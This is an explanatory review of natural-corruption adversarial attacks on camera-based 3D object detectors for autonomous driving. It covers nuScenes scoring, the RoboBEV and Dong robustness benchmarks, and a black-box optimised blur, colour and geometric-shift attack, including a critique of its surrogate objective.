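# Natural-corruption adversarial attacks on 3D object detectors in autonomous driving

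## How camera-based 3D detectors work and how they are scored

A camera-based 3D object detector is a neural network that takes images from the cameras around a car and returns 3D boxes with labels, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and positions in metres. Motion can blur the images, a different sensor can shift their colours, and a different lens or mount can displace or stretch the whole picture. These changes are called natural corruptions because they can occur in ordinary use, without an attacker. In a natural-corruption adversarial attack, a tester tries many settings of the blur, colours or displacement on one detector and keeps the setting that harms its performance the most.

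Robustness benchmarks usually degrade images with settings fixed in advance or drawn at random, without regard to the detector under test (random corruption). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, argued that this may hide how badly a detector can fail. They instead searched for the settings that hurt the detector most (optimised corruption), and the score of BEVDet, a well-known detector, fell to exactly zero under all three kinds of corruption they tried. The question behind these experiments is how much of such a drop comes from the search and how much from the corruption itself. Judging the answers takes some knowledge of how a detector turns pixels into positions in metres and what the score measures.

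### From six images to boxes in metres

Camera-based 3D detectors are usually tested on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues presented in *nuScenes* (2019). *OmniScene* (2025), a paper on scene understanding, still treats it as a standard benchmark. Two cars with identical sensors drove through Boston and Singapore, and the team selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. Annotators labeled two frames per second, drawing 1.4 million 3D boxes around objects. About a fifth of the annotated frames show rain, and roughly one in nine shows night. The official split reserves 150 scenes (6,019 frames) for validation. Attack experiments often use a small official subset, nuScenes-mini, because a search needs many runs of the detector on every frame.

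One frame consists of six images, each 1600 by 900 pixels. The front and side cameras each cover 70 degrees and point 55 degrees apart, so neighbouring views overlap slightly. The rear camera covers 110 degrees. The detector first uses the same network to reduce each image to a coarse grid of features (lists of numbers that describe what is visible in each patch). It then has to place these features in the space around the car. The basic difficulty is that a pixel gives the direction to an object but not its distance.

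Even the direction depends on the camera. The detector needs the camera's intrinsics, which are its focal length and image centre, to turn a pixel into a line of sight, and its extrinsics, which are its position and orientation on the car, to place that line in the scene. Together these make up the calibration, and nuScenes supplies it for every camera. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *BEVDet*, write the conversion in one line:

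point in camera coordinates = I⁻¹ × (pixel × d)

Here I is the intrinsic matrix, the pixel is the vector [x, y, 1], and d is the depth in metres. For example, a camera with a 70-degree horizontal field of view and an image 1,600 pixels wide has a focal length of about 1,140 pixels. An object that appears 114 pixels to the right of the image centre is 2 metres to the right of the camera's axis if its depth is 20 metres, and 4 metres to the right if its depth is 40 metres.

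If the image shifts by 160 pixels, a tenth of its width and the largest shift that Wang and colleagues allow, while the calibration and depth estimate stay the same, an object's estimated position moves sideways by 2.8 metres at a depth of 20 metres and by 5.6 metres at 40 metres. A real network may compensate for part of this shift, or may get the depth wrong as well, so these figures only indicate how large an error the geometry can produce by itself.

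Developers routinely flip, crop and rotate training images to add variety. Huang and colleagues write each such change as a matrix A and apply its inverse, A⁻¹, when converting pixels to positions, so that every object stays at its proper place in metres. BEVDet's training, as they describe it, therefore includes many moved images, but the geometry always accounts for the movement. A geometric corruption at test time moves the image without that correction, a case this training does not include.

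### Detectors that estimate depth and detectors that do not

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) divides camera-based detectors by how they handle the unknown distance to objects. Some estimate a depth for each pixel, while others skip that step and start from locations in 3D space.

BEVDet estimates depth for each position in the feature grid by assigning a probability to every distance between 1 and 60 metres, in small steps. It then places the features along the line of sight according to those probabilities, which produces a cloud of points in 3D. BEVDet collapses this cloud vertically into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down map of the scene, and a second network finds the boxes on that map. A wrong depth puts features in the wrong cell of the map, and the error carries through to every later step.

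The other family uses learned vectors called object queries, each representing a possible object. (Below, "query" alone means one run of the detector on one modified set of images.) Five models appear repeatedly in the attack experiments.

- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DETR3D*, turn each object query into a guessed 3D point, project the point into the images through the camera matrices, collect the features found there and correct the guess. The model repeats this in six layers.
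- ORA3D likewise represents objects as queries, which gather image features through attention, a learned weighting of what is relevant.
- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *PETR*, avoid the projection. They compute the 3D coordinates of 64 points along each line of sight, encode them and add the code to the image features, so that object queries can look features up by place.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, lay out a fixed grid of queries, one for each cell of the BEV map. Above each cell they take points at several heights, project them into the cameras and gather the features there.
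- PolarFormer predicts objects in polar coordinates, that is, by distance and bearing.

A detector that doesn't estimate depth can still need calibration. *FQ-PETR* (2025), a version of PETR for low-precision arithmetic, lists camera intrinsics and extrinsics as inputs alongside the images. PETR's 3D coordinates depend only on the calibration, so an engineer can compute them in advance. If the image shifts, these coordinates stay the same, and a car's features are matched with the coordinates of a spot beside the car.

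Some detectors also use earlier frames. BEVFormer stores its BEV features from the previous frame, shifts and rotates them to match the car's motion, and lets each cell of the new map draw on the old one. The first frame of a sequence has no earlier map, so the model uses duplicates of its current queries instead. Earlier frames help most with estimating speed, which is hard to judge from a single image, and with detecting partly hidden objects. Wang and colleagues report that the small BEVFormer scores 0.479 overall on clean images with earlier frames and 0.263 without them. However, a corrupted frame also affects the next one, because the model reuses its damaged features.

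### What counts as a correct detection

Scoring a detector requires deciding which predicted boxes are correct. In ordinary image detection, a box is correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Caesar and colleagues rejected that rule for nuScenes because a pedestrian occupies so little ground that a small error in position leaves no overlap. When they applied the rule, every published method they compared scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles. In nuScenes, a predicted box matches an object if it has the right class and its centre lies within a set distance of the object's centre on the ground plane, regardless of size and heading. Each predicted box can match only one object.

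The set distance is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres, and the evaluation computes an average precision for each class at each distance. It gradually lowers the confidence a box needs to count, recording the precision (the share of predicted boxes that match an object) and the recall (the share of real objects that have a match) at each step. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve, normalised so that a perfect detector gets 1. The evaluation discards the part of the curve where either precision or recall is below 10%, because scores there are noisy. If nothing remains, the average precision is zero. The mean average precision, mAP, is the mean of the forty values from ten classes and four distances.

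Displaced pictures can therefore lower mAP even when the detector still finds every object. For example, a detector that finds every object and raises no false alarms, but places every box 1.5 metres too far to the left, scores 0 at the 0.5 and 1 metre thresholds and 1 at the 2 and 4 metre thresholds, so its mAP is 0.5.

The score also changes in jumps. If a box drifts from 1.1 to 1.9 metres away from its object, the score stays the same, but a further drift of 20 centimetres loses a match. These jumps give a search algorithm little guidance, so Wang and colleagues have their search maximise a smoother surrogate objective built from the distances.

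mAP ignores how good the matched boxes are. The nuScenes detection score, NDS, adds five errors, all measured on matches within 2 metres: position (in metres), size (one minus the overlap once the centres and headings coincide), orientation (in radians), velocity (in metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing (one minus the share correct). The formula is

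NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

where the sum runs over the five errors, each averaged over the classes. Half of the score thus comes from mAP, and each error can contribute up to a tenth.

The 2021 DETR3D paper reports an mAP of 0.349 and errors of 0.716, 0.268, 0.379, 0.842 and 0.200, in the order above. Subtracting each error from 1 gives 0.284, 0.732, 0.621, 0.158 and 0.800, which add up to 2.595. Adding five times the mAP, or 1.745, gives 4.340, and a tenth of that is the NDS, 0.434. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, one version of BEVDet has the same mAP but an NDS of 0.417. It places objects more accurately than DETR3D but does worse on orientation, velocity and attributes. Detectors can therefore rank differently by mAP and by NDS.

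### What an NDS of exactly zero requires

An NDS of zero requires an mAP of zero and a value of 1 or more for each of the five mean errors. Bad velocity estimates can easily push the velocity error that high, but the size error stays well below 1 for any matched box of roughly the right dimensions. The evaluation sets all of a class's errors to 1 if the class does not reach 10% recall at the 2-metre matching distance, so in practice an NDS of zero means that all ten classes fell short of 10% recall. A single class above that limit, with a common size error of about 0.27, would add 0.007 to the NDS, enough to show up in a table with three decimals.

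Even very strong attacks normally leave a detector with a score above zero. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, altered individual pixels with full knowledge of each model and reduced PETR's mAP to 0.009. Its NDS was still 0.088, because the few remaining matches had passable sizes and attributes. BEVDet kept an NDS of 0.077 under the same attack. It is therefore surprising that Wang and colleagues report an mAP and NDS of 0.000 for BEVDet under each of colour shift, geometric change and motion blur. A detector gets this score if it returns no boxes or places every box more than 4 metres from any real object, but a fault in the test code could also give a working detector zero, and the score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

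### Average cases, worst cases and access to the model

Tests with random corruptions measure a detector's average performance over typical settings of a blur or a colour change. An adversarial test looks for the worst case, the lowest score that any allowed setting can produce. No search is guaranteed to find that score, so the true worst case may be lower than the published one.

An optimised corruption can do more harm than a single random draw both because the tester tries many settings and because an algorithm guides the search. If the harmful settings make up one thousandth of the allowed range, a benchmark that draws one setting per frame will almost always miss them. A tester who draws 2,000 settings at random and keeps the worst has about an 86% chance of finding one. Comparing an optimised corruption with a single random draw therefore overstates the algorithm's contribution, because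 repetition alone would have found some of that harm. A fair comparison uses a random search with the same number of runs.

Tests also differ in how much access the tester has to the detector. With white-box access, the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show whether brightening or darkening each pixel will increase the error. With black-box access, the tester can only submit images and read the predicted boxes, and each submission is one query. Wang and colleagues use black-box access, so their method applies to detectors whose internals are secret. The method does need the true boxes, because its objective measures how far the predictions are from them. A developer auditing a detector on annotated recordings has these boxes, but someone at the roadside usually doesn't.

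"Black-box" can also describe an attack that sends no queries to the target. In the 2023 attack study, Xie and colleagues trained a coloured patch on a substitute detector to which they had full access, then pasted it into new images for other detectors. This relies on transfer, the harm an attack does on models or frames other than those it was made for. A patch trained on FCOS3D, which processes each camera's image separately, cut PETR's performance by more than 70% relative to a random patch of the same size. This figure is not comparable with results from query-based attacks, which are also called black-box.

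The two classic adversarial attacks on detectors are pixel noise and patches. Pixel noise can change every value in the images separately, about 26 million of them in a nuScenes frame, but as Xie and colleagues concede, someone would have to alter the camera's images in real time. A patch is visible and covers only part of an object. An attacker could print one and stick it to a car, but it would not appear in ordinary driving. A natural corruption changes the whole image through a few settings, such as the angle of a blur or the size of a shift, and needs no attacker. A failure under natural corruption therefore bears more directly on everyday safety, provided that the settings really occur. They may not if an attack searches for the most harmful ones. Wang and colleagues choose separate settings for each of the six cameras based on their effect on one detector. Each fault is ordinary, but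 the combination may never occur on a real car.

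## What random corruption does to 3D detectors

When an optimised blur makes a detector fail, some of the damage would have occurred even with arbitrary blur settings. Two benchmarks help estimate how much. Both degrade images from the nuScenes validation set using fixed procedures, then run published detectors on them. Both teams call their dataset nuScenes-C, although the corruptions differ, so a "nuScenes-C score" can refer to either one.

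### The RoboBEV benchmark

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *RoboBEV*, tested 26 camera-based detectors. In their extended study of 2024, Xie and colleagues cover 33 models, of which 30 use cameras alone and three combine them with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. A few of the 33 draw maps or estimate depth instead of detecting objects. The benchmark has eight corruptions:

- Brightness, dark, fog and snow imitate light and weather.
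- Motion blur imitates a camera moving at speed, and colour quantisation stores each colour with fewer bits.
- Camera crash removes the same two, four or five of the six cameras throughout a sequence.
- Frame lost drops each camera independently in every frame, with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6.

Each corruption has an easy, a moderate and a hard level. For brightness, these levels add 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 to the brightness value in HSV, a colour format that stores brightness separately from hue and saturation. Motion blur uses a radius, which limits how far each point smears, and a sigma, which controls how quickly the smear fades towards its ends. Its levels are radius 15 with sigma 5, radius 15 with sigma 12, and radius 20 with sigma 15. The dataset has 866,736 images, covering 6,019 frames, six cameras, eight corruptions and three levels.

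The team chose these severity levels so that they "do not entirely destroy performance". The scale comes from ImageNet-C, an older benchmark of corrupted photographs with five severity levels. Motion blur and brightness use levels 2, 4 and 5, but snow stops at level 3. The published averages therefore cover only levels chosen to avoid a collapse in performance.

### Two measures of damage

RoboBEV summarises the results in two ways. The corruption error compares a detector with DETR3D under the same corruption, adding up the three severity levels:

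corruption error = Σ (1 − NDS) / Σ (1 − NDS of DETR3D)

The resilience rate compares a detector with its own clean score:

resilience rate = Σ NDS / (3 × clean NDS)

Under motion blur, BEVDet with a ResNet-50 image network averages an NDS of 0.2061, while DETR3D averages 0.2661. BEVDet's corruption error is therefore (1 − 0.2061) / (1 − 0.2661), or 108%. Its clean NDS is 0.3770, so its resilience rate is 0.2061 / 0.3770, or 55%. Averaging each measure over the eight corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better) and the mean resilience rate (mRR, higher is better).

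The table gives the scores under brightness and motion blur, with resilience rates in brackets.

| Detector | Clean NDS | Brightness | Motion blur | mCE (%) | mRR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.4224 | 0.4002 (94.7%) | 0.2661 (63.0%) | 100.00 | 70.77 |
| BEVFormer, small | 0.4787 | 0.3741 (78.2%) | 0.2570 (53.7%) | 102.40 | 59.07 |
| BEVFormer, base | 0.5174 | 0.4184 (80.9%) | 0.2695 (52.1%) | 97.97 | 60.40 |
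| PETR, ResNet-50 | 0.3665 | 0.2841 (77.5%) | 0.2299 (62.7%) | 111.01 | 61.26 |
| PETR, VoVNet | 0.4550 | 0.3858 (84.8%) | 0.2490 (54.7%) | 100.69 | 65.03 |
| PolarFormer, ResNet-101 | 0.4602 | 0.4304 (93.5%) | 0.3221 (70.0%) | 96.06 | 70.88 |
| PolarFormer, VoVNet | 0.4558 | 0.4280 (93.9%) | 0.2344 (51.4%) | 98.75 | 67.51 |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 0.3770 | 0.2565 (68.0%) | 0.2061 (54.7%) | 115.12 | 51.83 |
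| BEVDet, ResNet-101 | 0.3877 | 0.2554 (65.9%) | 0.2265 (58.4%) | 113.68 | 53.12 |
| BEVDet, ResNet-101, pre-trained | 0.3780 | 0.2599 (68.8%) | 0.2590 (68.5%) | 112.80 | 56.35 |
| BEVDet, Swin | 0.4037 | 0.2191 (54.3%) | 0.2128 (52.7%) | 116.48 | 46.26 |

The study gives two mCE values for the small BEVFormer, 101.23 in its overview table and 102.40 in its detailed table. The eight individual errors average 102.40, and 101.23 is the entry for camera crash, so the overview value is probably a copying error.

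Detectors with higher clean scores also tend to score higher under corruption, and Xie and colleagues describe the relation as close to linear. The share of its clean score that a detector keeps shows no such trend. Sparse4D has the best clean NDS in the benchmark, 0.544, but keeps a smaller share than DETR3D under all eight corruptions. Under motion blur, even its absolute score is lower, 0.251 against 0.266. A single-frame version of the small BEVFormer has the highest mRR, 77%, but a clean NDS of only 0.262.

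A low resilience rate can also reflect a strength on clean images. The base BEVFormer uses earlier frames to estimate speed, which adds about 0.06 to its clean NDS, and motion blur removes nearly all of that gain. DETR3D estimates speed poorly even on clean images, so its speed estimates add only about 0.01. Without the velocity term, the gap between their resilience rates under motion blur shrinks from 11 percentage points to about 7.

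Corruption reduces mAP more than NDS. Under motion blur, DETR3D keeps 63% of its NDS but only 43% of its mAP, and the ResNet-50 BEVDet keeps 55% of its NDS and 39% of its mAP.

The choice of image network can matter more than the choice of detector. Two versions of PolarFormer with different image networks have almost the same clean score, but under motion blur one scores 0.322 and the other 0.234. The size of the pixel change also does not predict the harm. Xie and colleagues compared pixel histograms for 300 images and found that motion blur shifted the distribution least but caused a large drop in score. Brightness shifted it clearly but, along with fog, did the least damage.

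### BEVDet's record

BEVDet needs a closer look because its score later falls to zero under optimised corruption. The ResNet-50 version has these resilience rates:

| Corruption | Resilience rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 68.04 |
| Camera crash | 65.94 |
| Fog | 65.28 |
| Colour quantisation | 63.87 |
| Motion blur | 54.67 |
| Frame lost | 51.03 |
| Dark | 29.23 |
| Snow | 16.58 |

All four versions of BEVDet have a higher corruption error than DETR3D under each of the eight corruptions, and their mean resilience rates are between 46% and 56%, compared with 71% for DETR3D. These figures do not support calling BEVDet resistant to natural corruption.

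The results are milder for motion blur alone. The ResNet-50 version loses about the same share of its score as BEVFormer. The pre-trained version, which starts from the weights of the detector FCOS3D, keeps 68.5% of its score, more than any other detector in the table except the ResNet PolarFormer. Under fog, however, the resilience rate of the ResNet-101 BEVDet fell from 64% without pre-training to 55% with it.

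Xie and colleagues blame BEVDet's weakness on depth estimation. They measured how far corruption changed the depth maps of BEVDepth, a related detector, and found the largest changes under snow and dark, where performance also dropped most. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison between detectors does not isolate depth estimation as the cause. The BEVDet versions take images of 704 by 256 pixels, while DETR3D's are 1600 by 900, about eight times as many pixels. Most of the depth-based detectors also lack pre-training. PETR with ResNet-50 has an mRR of 61% without pre-training, but its images have four times as many pixels as BEVDet's.

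Random corruption can bring a detector's score close to zero without any adversarial search. The Swin version of BEVDet averages an NDS of 0.049 in the dark and 0.068 in snow. A single-frame version of BEVerse, another depth-based detector, falls to 0.010 in the dark, with an mAP of 0.0005. A near-zero score alone is therefore not evidence of a clever search. However, all four versions of BEVDet keep more than half of their NDS under motion blur and brightness, so a zero under those corruptions would need further explanation.

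Training changes these figures a lot. In *RayD3D* (2026), which also uses RoboBEV, a BEVDet trained on the benchmark's corruptions has a resilience rate of 71.1% under motion blur, 91.7% under brightness, and 75.8% on average. Xie and colleagues saw a similar increase from training on the corruptions, and a smaller one from CLIP, an image network trained on captioned pictures. They advise against training on the corruptions when using RoboBEV to compare models, because the test then no longer measures how a model handles unfamiliar corruptions.

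### Dong and colleagues' benchmark

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 corruptions for cameras and LiDAR, each with five severities. They grouped them into weather, sensor, motion, object and alignment corruptions, and applied them to the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. They counted 24 models, with 11 on KITTI, 10 on nuScenes and three on Waymo, but several appear more than once, so only 19 are different. DETR3D, BEVFormer, FCOS3D and PGD are the only nuScenes models that rely on cameras alone, and the last two process each image separately.

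The summary measure is the relative corruption error, the share of clean performance that a detector loses:

relative corruption error = (clean mAP − corrupted mAP) / clean mAP

The corrupted mAP is an average over the applicable corruptions and all five severities. By this measure BEVFormer loses 45%, DETR3D 46%, PGD 54% and FCOS3D 57%. Detectors with LiDAR lose less than 20%.

Dong and colleagues conclude that motion-level corruptions do the most harm. These are motion blur, moving objects (blur on a fast object in the image and shifts in its LiDAR points) and motion compensation (distortion of the LiDAR data caused by an error in the car's estimate of its own movement). Much of the evidence comes from motion compensation, which cuts the mAP of CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, from 0.593 to 0.110 but does not apply to camera-only detectors.

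Published scores for the four camera-based detectors give a different order of severity. BEVFormer's mAP averages 0.200 under the two motion corruptions that affect images and 0.173 under image noise. FCOS3D and PGD also do worse under noise, averaging about half their motion score. Only DETR3D matches the headline finding by scoring lower under motion (0.138) than under noise (0.169). Snow is the worst single corruption for all four, reducing mAP to 0.051 for DETR3D and 0.057 for BEVFormer. The headline finding is therefore a poor guide to how motion blur compares with other faults in a camera-based detector.

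The two benchmarks also report different results for the same detectors under motion blur. Clean mAP is nearly identical in both benchmarks, at about 0.347 for DETR3D and 0.416 for the base BEVFormer. With motion blur, RoboBEV reports similar scores for the two detectors, 0.148 and 0.153, while Dong and colleagues report 0.111 and 0.198, which puts BEVFormer far ahead. The teams chose different blur settings and averaged over different numbers of severity levels. Those choices alone can move the random baseline by about 0.04 in either direction, so a modest gap between an optimised blur and a published random one is weak evidence that the optimisation caused it.

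The two benchmarks also give different results for bright light. RoboBEV's brightness corruption cuts BEVFormer's mAP from 0.416 to 0.331, but strong sunlight in the other benchmark leaves the model's mAP unchanged.

Neither benchmark provides a baseline for shifted images. RoboBEV contains no geometric corruption. Dong and colleagues shear, scale and rotate objects inside their boxes, but they do not shift the whole image. They also add errors to the calibration between camera and LiDAR, but only test this on detectors that use both. The benchmarks cover colour only partially, because they change brightness and quantisation but not hue.

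Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) averages results over the 27 corruptions and five severities, as Dong and colleagues did. *MambaFusion* (2026), a detector that combines cameras and LiDAR, has an mAP of 0.749 on clean data and 0.685 under corruption, a loss of 8.55%. However, that paper describes nuScenes-C as having 20 corruption types in four categories, so results under that name need checking before anyone compares them. The MambaFusion result also doesn't update the figures for detectors without LiDAR.

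### The case for random testing and its limit

Xie and colleagues defend random corruption by arguing that the average case occurs often in real driving. Random corruption is also practical for comparing detectors, because every detector receives the same damaged images and a fixed random seed (the starting number that determines all the random draws) makes the test repeatable. A difference between two detectors therefore cannot come from luck in the draws or from one team having searched harder than another.

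*NCGR* (2026), a study of wrongly positioned cameras, tests all methods on the same camera subsets with matched disturbances. It also repeats one test with three further seeds, rotating five cameras by up to 15 degrees and displacing them by up to 0.1 metres along each axis. Repeating a test with different seeds shows how much the result depends on the random draw, which a single seed cannot show.

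Random testing also takes little compute. Testing one corruption in RoboBEV takes about 18,000 detector runs, one for each frame at each severity level. A search that used 2,000 queries per frame would need about 12 million.

There is some evidence that simulated corruptions resemble real ones. Xie and colleagues trained FCOS3D on daytime images, with and without simulated corruptions, and tested it on real night recordings. Adding the corruptions raised its NDS from 0.085 to 0.125. When they trained it on dry weather and tested it in rain, the corruptions raised its NDS from 0.320 to 0.330. The simulations evidently capture something useful about darkness, and perhaps a little about rain, but neither experiment tests whether simulated motion blur looks like blur from a moving car.

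Average scores under corruption describe performance at the chosen settings. An estimate for ordinary driving would need to weight each fault by how often it occurs. RoboBEV gives equal weight to a slightly bright image and to the loss of five cameras out of six, although the second must be far rarer. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) tests its sensor corruptions at a single severity level. Real faults can also coincide, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, for instance when a car meets an unusual object in bad weather.

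The main limitation is that the corruption settings do not depend on the detector under test. Even when they happen to expose a failure, the average may hide it. Wang and colleagues show a frame in which a motion blur that people can barely see misleads DETR3D, but DETR3D's average of 0.266 does not show that such a slight blur can mislead it.

A detector that performs well on average can still perform badly in the worst case. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, attacked detectors with gradient-based pixel noise and found that BEV models detect objects better on clean images but withstand the attacks less well. The link between clean and corrupted scores in RoboBEV therefore need not extend to attacks. Pixel noise is not a natural corruption, though, so the same models might rank differently under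 an optimised blur.

Published scores under random corruption are therefore an imperfect control for an optimised attack. *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026), which introduces a corruption benchmark on nuScenes, applies each corruption to all six cameras at once because its authors consider this realistic. Wang and colleagues let the settings differ between cameras. If their attack does more harm than such a benchmark, the cause could be the search for harmful settings, the freedom to vary them by camera, or a wider range of settings. A random control isolates the effect of the search only if it draws settings from the attack's own range, separately for each camera.

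## An attack built from geometric shifts, colour changes and motion blur

The attack's range is a set of bounds on a few numbers per camera. Wang and colleagues, who published it at the AAAI conference in 2025, use four numbers for scaling and translation, three for colour and two for motion blur. Each of the six cameras gets its own values, which makes 24, 18 and 12 settings in total. The tester then solves this problem:

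find the settings θ within the bounds that maximise L(F(S_θ(x)), y)

Here x is a frame of six images, S_θ is the corruption with settings θ, F is the detector, y is the list of true boxes, and L measures how far the detector's output is from y. In the main comparison of detectors, the search restarts for every frame, so one camera's image can shift left in one annotated frame and right in the next, half a second later.

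The bounds mostly depend on a strength, γ. For motion blur, γ is the size of the kernel, the small grid of weights that spreads each point over its neighbours.

| Setting, per camera | Bounds | Strengths tried | Strength in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical scaling factor | 1 − γ to 1 + γ | 0.04 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Horizontal and vertical shift | −γ to γ, times the width or height | 0.04 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
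| Hue | −πγ to πγ | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Saturation | 1 − γ to 1 + γ | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Brightness | −γ to γ | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Blur angle | −π to π | kernels of 5, 7, 9 and 11 pixels | 9 pixels |
| Blur direction | −1 to 1 | kernels of 5, 7, 9 and 11 pixels | 9 pixels |

The first two rows differ from the paper, which appears to swap their bounds. It gives the horizontal scaling factor a range of −γW to γW, where W is the image width, and the shift a range of 1 − γ to 1 + γ. With γ at 0.1 and an image 1,600 pixels wide, those ranges would let the picture shrink 160-fold or become its mirror image, but move by only about one pixel. The paper's text allows scaling and translation by up to 10% of the image's size, which fits the bounds as listed here.

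### Moving and stretching the picture

The geometric corruption computes, for each pixel (x′, y′) of the new image, the place (x, y) in the original from which to take its colour:

x = s_h × x′ + t_h

y = s_v × y′ + t_v

The factors s_h and s_v scale the image horizontally and vertically, and t_h and t_v shift it. The equations map positions in the new image back to the old one, so a factor above 1 shrinks the image. With positions measured from the image centre, an object 440 pixels to the right moves to 400 pixels when s_h is 1.1 and to 489 pixels when it is 0.9.

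Scaling can disturb a detector's estimates of depth as well as direction. At a factor of 1.1 along both axes, a car looks about 9% smaller, as it would from 10% farther away. A detector that relied only on apparent size would place a car that is 20 metres away at 22 metres. The two factors are independent, so the attack can also squash a car along one axis and stretch it along the other, which no change of distance would do.

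Anyone who reruns the attack needs to check which units the shifts are in. Wang and colleagues warp the images with a Spatial Transformer Network, a standard module that conventionally measures positions from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other. In those units, a shift of 0.1 is a twentieth of the image width (80 pixels) rather than a tenth (160 pixels).

### Changing colours and adding blur

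For colour, the attack converts each image to hue, saturation and brightness (HSB, another name for RoboBEV's HSV format) and changes all pixels by the same amounts:

new hue = (hue + θ_hue) mod 2π

new saturation = min(max(θ_sat × saturation, 0), 1)

new brightness = min(max(brightness + θ_brt, 0), 1)

At a strength of 0.3, the hue can shift by up to 54 degrees either way, enough to make a red tail light almost yellow. Saturation can rise or fall by up to 30%. Brightness can change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attack adds 0.3, the clipping in the last formula sets every pixel that was above 0.7 to exactly 1, which erases the detail among those pixels. The largest brightness change lies between RoboBEV's easy and moderate levels.

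Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a short line:

new image(p) = Σ w_i × image(p + i × u)

Here p is the pixel's position, u is a step of one pixel at the chosen angle, and i runs from −4 to 4 for a kernel of 9. The second setting, the direction d, tilts the weights. In Kornia, the image library that Wang and colleagues use, the weights before rotation are

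w_i = (1 − d × i/4) / 9

At d = 0 all nine weights are equal. At d = 1 they fall steadily from 2/9 at one end of the line to zero at the other. Turning the line by 180 degrees and reversing the sign of d gives the same blur, so the allowed range contains every blur twice. Unequal weights also shift the picture by at most 1.7 pixels, or about 3 centimetres for an object 20 metres away, which is too little to explain any serious harm from this corruption.

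Wang and colleagues describe a 9-pixel blur kernel as moderate by RoboBEV's standards. It looks mild in length, since even RoboBEV's easiest blur has a radius of 15 pixels, although the weights in RoboBEV's blur fade with distance. The comparison depends on the resolution at which the code applies the blur, which the paper does not give. If the detector has already reduced the image to 704 pixels across, a 9-pixel smear corresponds to about 20 pixels in the original.

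### From average precision to a sum of distances

The search needs a score for every setting it tries on a frame. mAP is a poor choice because it changes in jumps and is awkward to compute for a single frame. The official evaluation pools the detections from all frames before drawing a precision curve for each class, but a single frame may contain no objects of some classes, such as bicycles.

Wang and colleagues start from the matching rule behind mAP. For each real object v, let d_v be the distance on the ground plane to the nearest predicted box of the same class. The number of matches at a threshold τ is

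matches = Σ [1 if d_v ≤ τ, otherwise 0]

This count also moves in jumps, because each object contributes either 0 or 1. To get a smoother quantity, they add up the distances themselves and cap each one at the threshold:

L = Σ min(d_v, τ)

Suppose that a frame has three real objects, the threshold is 2 metres, and the nearest boxes of the right class are 0.4, 1.5 and 3.0 metres away. The surrogate objective caps each distance at 2 metres, so it equals 0.4 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.9, and there are two matches. If a corruption changes the distances to 1.1, 2.3 and 3.0 metres, the objective rises to 1.1 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 5.1, and only one match remains. Part of the increase comes from the first box moving from 0.4 to 1.1 metres, although that object still has its match. A count of matches would not register this movement, but the surrogate objective does, so it can guide the search towards settings that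 push boxes further away even before a match is lost.

Splitting the sum into missed and matched objects shows its relation to the count:

L = τ × (number of missed objects) + (sum of the distances of the matched objects)

A larger L therefore usually means fewer matches, but not always. Distances of 1.9, 1.9 and 3.0 metres give an L of 5.8, more than the 5.1 above, even though two objects are matched instead of one. Of these two settings, a search that maximised L would keep the one that did less damage.

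L requires the true boxes, so it suits a developer's test better than a live attack. An attacker could try to use the detector's own output on the clean images instead. However, with the budget used in the comparison of detectors, the attack would still need up to 2,500 runs per frame while the scene kept changing.

### Where the surrogate and mAP part ways

The cap keeps the search from focusing on objects that the detector has already lost. Without it, moving one box from 30 to 60 metres away from its object would raise L more than breaking ten matches. However, the cap also removes any reward for pushing a box past the larger matching distances. With a threshold of 2 metres, L reaches its maximum when every box is 3 metres from its object, even though all the boxes still match at 4 metres. With no false alarms, mAP would then be 0.25 and NDS 0.125. With a threshold of 1 metre, L would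 reach its maximum with boxes only 1.5 metres away, and mAP could still be 0.5. BEVDet's score of exactly zero is therefore lower than maximising L requires.

False detections do not raise L, because the sum runs over real objects only. A corruption that makes a detector report twenty cars on an empty road could cause emergency braking, but L would stay the same. A false box can lower L if it lands near a real object of its class. mAP falls when confident false boxes appear, so the attack may miss settings that damage precision.

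The formula also accepts any box with the right label, regardless of its confidence, whereas average precision depends on how the boxes rank by confidence. If a corruption lowered the confidence of all correct boxes below that of the false ones without moving any boxes, mAP would drop, but L would not change unless the code discarded low-confidence boxes first.

L and mAP also weight the classes differently. In a frame with thirty cars and one bicycle, the cars account for nearly all of L, whereas mAP gives cars and bicycles a tenth of the weight each. The search will therefore tend to focus on common classes, even when a rare one would be easier to break.

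The remaining problem is that L is not fully continuous. Wang and colleagues claim continuity only for matched pairs, and that claim holds as long as the boxes move smoothly. If a different box becomes the nearest one, the minimum distance still changes continuously. But if the nearest box disappears, or its label changes from car to truck, d_v can jump from 0.4 metres to far above the threshold. The cap keeps each object's jump below τ, but many objects can jump at once. These jumps affect the search algorithm, whose convergence guarantee assumes a continuous objective.

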